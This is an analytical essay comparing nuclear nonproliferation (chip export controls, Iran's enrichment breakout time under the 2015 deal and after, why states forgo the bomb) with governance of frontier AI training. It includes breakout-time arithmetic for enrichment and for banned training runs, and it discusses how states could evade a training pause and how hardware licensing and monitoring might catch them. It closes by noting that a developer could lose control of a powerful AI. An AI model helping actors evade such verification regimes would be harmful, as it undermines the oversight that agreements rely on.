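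Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government had allowed H200 sales to China in January. McGuire expects Congress to pass stronger controls by the end of the year, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips.

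### Are chips a chokepoint?

Horowitz and Kahn say that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. But chips are easier to count than plutonium, and controls on them can still be useful if some chips get through. A single bomb's worth of plutonium can transform a country's position, so a nuclear control that let a third of the material through would have failed completely. Frontier AI takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and a country that smuggles in a third of its supply may still be short.

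Rapid progress in AI chips also helps the countries that control exports. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a stock of stolen chips soon matters less. Enrichment technology changes far more slowly. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes an American effort to enrich uranium with lasers that ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before its owner gave up in 1999. Huawei is trying to catch up with chips that keep improving, whereas Kemp's countries were catching up with a machine that did not change. Huawei's latest chip still lags the H100 of 2022, according to the Hudson Institute, which cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own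 chip industry.

However, chips have many lawful uses. A customs officer has reason to inspect centrifuge parts addressed to a trading company in Dubai, but a shipment of AI chips to a Malaysian data centre looks like ordinary trade, and usually is. A company can also rent chips abroad and download its model, whereas a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the product across a border. Developers may not need all their chips in one place either. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* describes how the company Together trained a model in 2022 on assorted chips linked by slow internet connections, though the model was far from the frontier.

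Copying is the largest gap in chip controls. The controls limit how widely a country can use AI and how fast it can train new models, but they don't stop it from getting a capable model by downloading open weights or distilling an existing model.

How much this matters depends on which danger the controls are meant to prevent. If the United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China, it only needs to keep China short of the newest chips, and leaky controls can do that for some years. If the fear is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the dangerous level of ability stays roughly fixed while better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reach. Chips, like centrifuges, would then put that level within reach of more buyers each year.

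## Breakout time and the Iran nuclear deal

Export controls can do little about a country that already makes its own centrifuges, as Iran does using designs from the Khan network. Such a country has nuclear latency, meaning it has the technology to build a bomb but has not built one. Japan also has nuclear latency, since it has enrichment and reprocessing plants. Latency is hard to reverse because engineers remember what they have learned. Negotiators with Iran therefore focused on breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to do so.

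### Most of the work comes early

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, the work is:

SWU = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*)

Here *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

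The IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 comes to 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90%. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, making this from natural uranium takes 6,062 kilograms of feed and leaves 6,035 kilograms of waste:

(27.8 × 1.758) + (6,035 × 5.771) − (6,062 × 4.869) ≈ 5,360 SWU

A country that starts with enriched uranium has much less enrichment left to do. The last three rows below assume that the waste contains as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so the plant can reuse it as feed.

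| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work remaining | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67%, for power reactors | 838 kg | 1,457 SWU | 73% |
| 20% | 129 kg | 433 SWU | 92% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 98% |

Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has only 26, so more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 is already gone. Uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so very little is left to remove.

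### How the 2015 deal produced a year's warning

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the Obama administration estimated its breakout time at two to three months. The United States wanted about a year, long enough to detect a breakout, try diplomacy and sanctions, and prepare an attack if those failed. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limits that would extend its breakout time to about a year. In return, the six countries lifted most nuclear sanctions.

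| Limit or check | Effect on breakout | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium | Slows the work | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | Leaves more than a quarter of the work undone | January 2031 |
| A stock of 203 kg of enriched uranium | Less than a quarter of the feed for one bomb | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Keeps enrichment where it is easier to attack | January 2031 |
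| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Makes it harder to equip a secret plant | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Makes it harder to supply one | January 2041 |

A first-generation Iranian centrifuge does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Starting with 203 kilograms of uranium at 3.67% would save Iran about 945 SWU. The breakout time is then:

(5,360 − 945) / 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years

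Each limit depended on the others. With the same 5,060 centrifuges and enough uranium enriched to 60%, the calculated breakout time is nine days, not counting the time needed to rearrange the machines and fill them with gas. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium.

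The deal also let inspectors seek access to suspicious undeclared sites, with a procedure for settling disputes within 24 days. Until October 2025, any of the other parties could restore UN sanctions through a procedure called "snapback", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

The expiry dates were the deal's most controversial feature. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran was allowed to use better centrifuges. He argued that without the deal Iran would reach that point much sooner.

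### From a year to less than a week

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the deal's expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages. It passed the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment level in July 2019, and began enriching to 20% in January 2021. The next month it stopped giving inspectors the extra access it had allowed under the deal, including access to its centrifuge workshops. In April 2021, after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%.

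| Period or date | American estimate of breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| While Iran kept to the deal | About 12 months |
| February 2023 | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week |

Iran denies wanting a bomb and insists on its right to civilian nuclear technology, according to The New Arab's *IAEA stresses 'urgency' to verify Iran's nuclear material* (2026). It had little civilian use for so much uranium enriched to 60%, which was more useful for pressuring other governments. American intelligence agencies still judged in early 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

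### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

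The known figures for Iran's enriched uranium come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which estimates the stock as of 13 June 2025. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. That is enough for about ten bombs, at 42 kilograms each. Enriching all of it to 90% would take around 1,200 SWU, about the same as producing enough for one bomb from uranium at 5%. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20% and about six tonnes enriched up to 5%.

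The IAEA cannot say how much of this uranium remains or where it is. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that the agency told Iran as early as July 2025 that the monthly check on highly enriched uranium was overdue. Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that it believed a significant amount of the 60% material was in those tunnels, according to Reuters. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

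Diplomacy did not fully restore the inspectors' access. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August 2025. Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo in September, but UN sanctions returned later that month, though Iran considers them void. In November the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran did let inspectors into most of the sites that had not been bombed.

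American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a much longer war. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Diluting the 60% material to 3.67% would have raised the enrichment work remaining for each bomb nearly thirteenfold. Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

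The memorandum gave negotiators 60 days to reach a full agreement, but they failed, and it collapsed over conflicting interpretations, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed after only 15 days. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that he is open to discussing Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% but refuses to send it abroad. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment.

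By November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 4 December, *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026) reported that no direct talks were planned. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first, and Trump had said he would not decide on his next steps before the new year.

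### What the number leaves out

Estimating breakout time accurately requires knowing how much usable uranium and how many working centrifuges a country has. Outsiders have not known either figure for Iran since the strikes of June 2025. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time by wrecking the known plants, but they also made that time impossible to calculate with any confidence.

The usual estimate also assumes that a country will use its declared plants, where inspectors would notice. Iran had hidden nuclear work before 2003, so critics of the 2015 deal had good reason to worry about secret sites. Such sites are more dangerous if a country already has highly enriched uranium to feed into them. A hidden plant with 174 newer centrifuges, each doing perhaps five SWU a year, would need more than six years to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium, but about seven weeks from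 uranium already enriched to 60%. The deal's limits on Iran's stock of enriched uranium therefore gave some protection against secret plants too.

Another objection is that once Iran had enough fissile material, it would still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape it, and build the explosives and detonators around it. American estimates of how long a first crude device would take have ranged from several months to a year or more, and estimates for a warhead that fits on a missile are longer. Negotiators focused on enrichment because it requires large plants that inspectors can watch, while weapon designers can work in ordinary buildings. Brundage notes that a decision to build a weapon is harder to verify than enrichment, and that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made one.

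A longer breakout time is also useful only if governments use it. Defenders of the deal hoped that 10 or 15 years would allow relations to improve or produce a longer agreement, but the United States left after less than three. Over the next seven years officials could see breakout time falling, and they tried sanctions, sabotage and more talks. They had enough warning, but could not agree on terms that Iran would accept and that a later American president would keep.

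### How long would a banned training run take?

Suppose countries agreed to ban AI training runs above a certain size. The breakout time would be:

time = computation required / (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. For a banned run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that:

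10²⁷ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A tenfold improvement in algorithms would let a developer reach the same level of ability with 10²⁶ FLOP, in 29 days. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated in 2024, an improvement of that size would take a little over two years. Ten times as many chips would shorten the run just as much.

The formula can also be solved for the number of chips, much as the negotiators of 2015 found a limit on centrifuges. Keeping the breakout time at a year would mean limiting each country to about 79,000 of these chips, and to only 7,900 after the tenfold improvement. Leading companies already use far more than that. The 2015 deal restricted Iran's research on better centrifuges, but an AI agreement would have to cope with better algorithms from anywhere in the world.

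Regulators can also slow a run by lowering utilisation, the share of the chips' power that a developer can use. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory speed and the connections between chips limit utilisation, and their proposals include restrictions on those connections. If poor connections cut utilisation to 10%, the 290-day run would take more than three years.

A partly trained model is roughly equivalent to Iran's 60% uranium. A developer that stopped legally at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could save the model and would need only 29 more days to reach 10²⁷. An agreement would therefore have to count the training already done as well as the chips. Shipping the saved model abroad would not help much, because the developer could keep a copy.

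### What could governments do in that time?

Under snapback, UN sanctions returned 30 days after the European governments gave notice, and sanctions take months or years to have much effect. A 29-day training run would be over before the sanctions returned. Inspectors who visited every three months might miss the run. Iran would also have needed months after a breakout to build a weapon, whereas a developer might be able to use a new model within weeks.

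If one country breaks a pause on AI training, the other could respond by resuming its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the country that is behind cheats in secret. The leader must detect this and restart before the other country catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A plan for detecting cheating and restarting that takes nine months would therefore be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. The paper suggests tightening the standard over time, adding safeguards or scheduling an earlier end to the pause. But restarting protects only the leader's position, and if the countries paused because the models themselves were dangerous, it would leave them with two dangerous projects.

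Stopping the run would be better, and governments would need to agree beforehand who could order it and on what evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose offline licensing, under which chips would stop working unless their owner regularly received a new licence. Governments could then stop a suspected cheat by withholding the next licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that with nearly continuous monitoring, a cheat would have to gain a decisive advantage quickly, perhaps within hours. This would make cheating much less attractive, though it depends on hardware that a government could not secretly defeat. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. Turning off an important safety feature, for instance, requires no long training run.

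A country could also leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) bases the notice period for withdrawal on how long the remaining members would need to stay ahead of a new competitor. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre is expected to take 12. According to the paper, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers can spend the last months preparing to race. Critics of the 2015 Iran deal had a similar concern about its limits expiring.

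Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement and to give up its large chip clusters under supervision during that time. Alternatively, countries could from the start keep important equipment abroad, where others could seize it. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad in 2015, but it was about to get sanctions relief in return. A country leaving an AI agreement would have much less reason to hand over its chips.

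## Why states build, forgo or give up the bomb, and why forecasts overshot

Many countries could have built a bomb more easily than Iran and never tried. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the end of that decade six countries had them, or seven if India's 1974 test counts, and today nine do. Forecasters were fairly good at judging which countries could build a bomb but much worse at judging which ones wanted to.

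### Scoring the forecasts

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviewed sixty years of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. Some forecasts predicted what countries would do and others only what they could do, so it is a little unfair to judge the second kind by what countries did.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could build a few bombs within five years | Two did (France and China) |
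| Robert McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within a decade | Two (China and Israel) |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Six or seven |
| Leonard Beaton, a British strategist, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear powers by 1995 | Eight |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and incentives | Two built bombs (Pakistan and South Africa) |

Every country that built the bomb had already appeared on at least one forecaster's list. But Yusuf calculates that there would be at least 19 nuclear powers if all the leading suspects had gone ahead. McNamara's list became more accurate with time, as four of his eight countries eventually built weapons. He had also told Kennedy that the motive to build them seemed high for China, moderate to high for Israel, and low or unclear for most of the others, but Kennedy's public warning left these distinctions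 out.

Forecasters who overestimated how many states would get the bomb could still miss what a particular country was doing. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought China would have no highly enriched uranium ready before 1966, but it tested a uranium bomb in October 1964. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, describes a similar British mistake. In 1969 British intelligence thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years and promised at least six months' warning of a full-scale test. It gave no such warning before India's test in May 1974, although it had allowed that a simple demonstration might come at short notice.

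Scholars disagree about whether analysts more often overestimated or underestimated nuclear programs. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American estimates of 16 countries that sought the bomb and found far more overestimates than underestimates. Good Authority, a political science website, describes archival research that found the reverse, with Pakistan and North Korea among the countries underestimated. The comparison of India and Argentina found that agencies exaggerated mainly when they expected an arms race. The answer probably depends on which countries a study includes and whether it scores estimates of their intentions or their technical progress.

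The most encouraging evidence comes from Miller (2021), who scored 199 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons and found that close to 80% were correct. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Most of the early errors were false alarms. In 1957 and 1958, analysts said 32 times that a country was seeking the bomb or would do so, and they were right 14 times. Miller concludes that they learned from these failures. If so, Kennedy gave his warning some three years after his own analysts had become much better at judging other countries' intentions. But knowing that a government wants a bomb does not reveal when it will have one. The study also left out 54 assessments that were too vague to score.

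### Security, domestic politics and prestige

The usual explanation is that countries build nuclear weapons when they face a serious threat and have no ally they can trust to deter it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) calls this the security model and adds two others. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote a bomb because it serves their own interests, and they use foreign threats to justify it. In the norms model, leaders want a bomb, or refuse one, because of what it symbolizes about their country. Sagan compares this to the national airlines that small, poor countries have founded because a modern country is supposed to have one.

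India is his main case for domestic politics. It fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later, but India did not start a crash programme or consistently seek a nuclear power's protection. Its leaders and scientists argued about the bomb for years, and one head of its atomic energy commission stopped the work on explosives. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test on the advice of a few aides and scientists. Her defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the test. She was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. No record shows why she approved it, so the evidence that domestic politics drove her decision is circumstantial.

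*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that security concerns influence domestic politics and norms, so neither can replace the security model. This is a fair point, since Indira Gandhi's scientists would have found it harder to win support for a bomb if India had not bordered a nuclear-armed China. But a theory that treats every domestic dispute as really a security concern would be almost impossible to disprove.

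The political scientist Etel Solingen offers a more specific domestic explanation. Leaders whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid the bomb, because a weapons programme frightens investors and invites sanctions. Leaders who rely on protected industries and the armed forces are less exposed to those risks. Argentina and Brazil fit this pattern well, since both gave up their nuclear ambitions as more market-friendly civilian governments replaced military ones, although the threats they faced had hardly changed. The pattern is a poor guide to India, which began opening its economy in 1991 but tested again in 1998.

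### Countries that stopped

Sweden began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s its military leaders wanted small nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organisation strongly opposed the bomb, so parliament kept putting off the decision. Officers then started to worry that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. The Soviet Union was no less dangerous by then, so cost and party politics explain Sweden's decision to forgo the bomb better than a change in the threat does, though Swedish leaders also expected American help in a war.

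South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to hold up loans for power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor much like India's. The United States made Taiwan stop reprocessing work in 1977, and shut down its weapons programme in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese engineer who had been spying for the CIA fled to America.

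Both countries started programmes despite depending on exports, but that dependence made them easier to stop. Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. Miller attributes the decline to an American policy, begun in 1976, of making military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb.

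South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed six bombs to deter the Soviet Union and its Cuban allies in Angola, and that the threat had passed. Sagan doubts this explanation. The research began in 1971, four years before Cuban troops arrived in large numbers, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. De Klerk asked for plans to dismantle the weapons in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. His officials later burned the programme's records, which suggests they did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bomb.

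Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991. Russia controlled the launch codes, but Ukraine's skilled missile engineers might eventually have bypassed them. Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, aid and written assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Sagan thinks norms influenced the decision. In 1960 France had expected a bomb to bring it prestige, but by the 1990s a new nuclear state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. A Ukrainian arsenal might have prevented these attacks, or it might have provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s, before Ukraine could use it.

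Libya gave up its programme in December 2003. Sanctions had hurt its oil industry, American troops had just overthrown Saddam Hussein, and the seizure of the *BBC China* had shown that Western spies knew about its centrifuges. Any of these could have been decisive. In 2011 rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea publicly cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. What happened to Ukraine and Libya makes it harder to persuade other governments to give up a weapon in exchange for promises.

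### Why statistics predict so little

Researchers have tried to explain proliferation across all countries with factors such as rivalries, alliances, wealth and trade. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell retested the factors from earlier studies and found that most were little help in predicting cases outside the data used to fit the models. One likely reason, according to Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), is that most studies assume the causes were the same in 2010 as in 1945, even though nuclear technology had become easier to get and the NPT had taken effect.

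Countries also start weapons programmes so rarely that even a very good model would greatly overestimate how many were about to seek the bomb. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of the years in which a country starts a programme and wrongly flags 5% of other years. With 18 starts in 6,500 country-years, it would give about 16 correct warnings and 324 false ones, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be right.

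### How much did treaties and controls contribute?

The largest group of predicted nuclear powers never built the bomb, and export controls cannot explain why. West Germany, Japan, Canada, Italy and Sweden were on lists of capable countries by 1960, but suppliers did not publish their first trigger list until 1974. Most of these countries had American protection, and most had little wish for a bomb. In 1960 American intelligence expected European allies to abstain as long as they trusted the American guarantee. But protection was not always enough, since Britain and France built bombs as American allies.

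Controls mattered more for countries with weak industries, such as Libya, and the treaty probably also helped. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits the combination of treaties, American security commitments and penalties, and the cases suggest that each made the others more effective. American threats worked on South Korea, for example, because it relied on the alliance. Overall, lack of demand seems to have been the main reason for restraint among rich countries, while controls mainly delayed the poorer ones.

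The technical barrier to building a bomb may now be falling. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warn that general-purpose AI models could replace some of the experts a weapons programme needs, because companies train them to be good at all of science. Montgomery, whom they cite, expects governments that struggled with earlier technologies to struggle with AI too. If Allison and Herzog are right, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons will depend even more on whether governments want them.

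### Who wants frontier AI?

A bomb earns no money, and its owner must guard and maintain it for decades. Sweden could forgo the bomb and buy aircraft instead, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose economic growth, military uses and prestige. Hatz discusses work by Barnhart, who used the race to the Moon to show how far prestige can drive technological competition and suggested that the same could happen between the United States and China. Several governments already pay for national language models that are unlikely to match the best American or Chinese ones, partly for prestige, which is also why small countries founded airlines.

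The domestic coalition for AI is also much stronger than the one for the bomb was. India's nuclear scientists needed a prime minister's approval and government money. AI companies have their own money and customers, and they can tell politicians that any limit would help China. The motives that kept countries from building the bomb apply to AI unevenly.

**Security guarantees.** The United States could promise to defend its allies against AI-enabled attacks and give them access to its best models. This would weaken their security reason for building their own models, but not their economic one. An ally might also doubt that access would last through a trade dispute, much as South Korea doubted American protection after the United States withdrew troops. No one can give a company a similar guarantee against its competitors unless a government stops all the companies at once.

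Training a frontier model already costs too much for most countries and companies, and many large firms that could afford it choose to rent someone else's model. But for the leading developers the cost is an investment, and the price of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

Owning a powerful AI model is a source of pride, as owning a bomb was for France in 1960. Ukraine's experience suggests that pride can give way to stigma, but with nuclear weapons this took decades and a treaty that nearly every country had joined. Governments also agreed on what a nuclear bomb does, while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Stigma seems more likely to attach to particular uses of AI, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, than to owning or training a model.

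Solingen argues that governments seeking foreign trade and investment tend to forgo nuclear weapons. With AI, the same motive works the other way, because a government that wants foreign investment has reason to welcome data centres. Dependence on trade still gives suppliers leverage. A country or company that needs American chips is in something like South Korea's position in 1975, and proposals to supply chips to those who accept safety rules rely on this. But nobody has similar leverage over the United States, and American leverage over China may not last.

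### Is the spread of AI inevitable?

The nuclear forecasters' main mistake was to assume that states able to build the bomb would intend to. People who call the spread of AI inevitable make the same assumption with more justification, since most of those who can build or use a capable model also want to. Their prediction has already largely come true for ordinary AI because of open-weight models.

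Most countries never built a bomb because they could get what they needed from someone else, and the number of frontier AI developers could stay small for the same reason. Profits from ordinary AI do not show that governments want to build superintelligence or hand their weapons over to machines, so predictions that every capable government will do either need separate evidence.

Believing that proliferation is inevitable can also limit what governments try. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that experts shared a view of nuclear history that left policymakers little room for new ideas. In December 1975 the CIA thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out" the arrival of new nuclear powers, and named South Korea and Taiwan among the candidates. South Korea cancelled its reprocessing plant the next month, and neither ever built a bomb.

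That success depended on pressing two governments that needed American protection. Restraint in AI would have to include the leading developers, and having few of them is only limited reassurance. If Kennedy had been right, there would have been perhaps three times as many nuclear powers, but each would still have had to decide to use its weapons. A single developer that lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI system could harm everyone without anyone having decided to.
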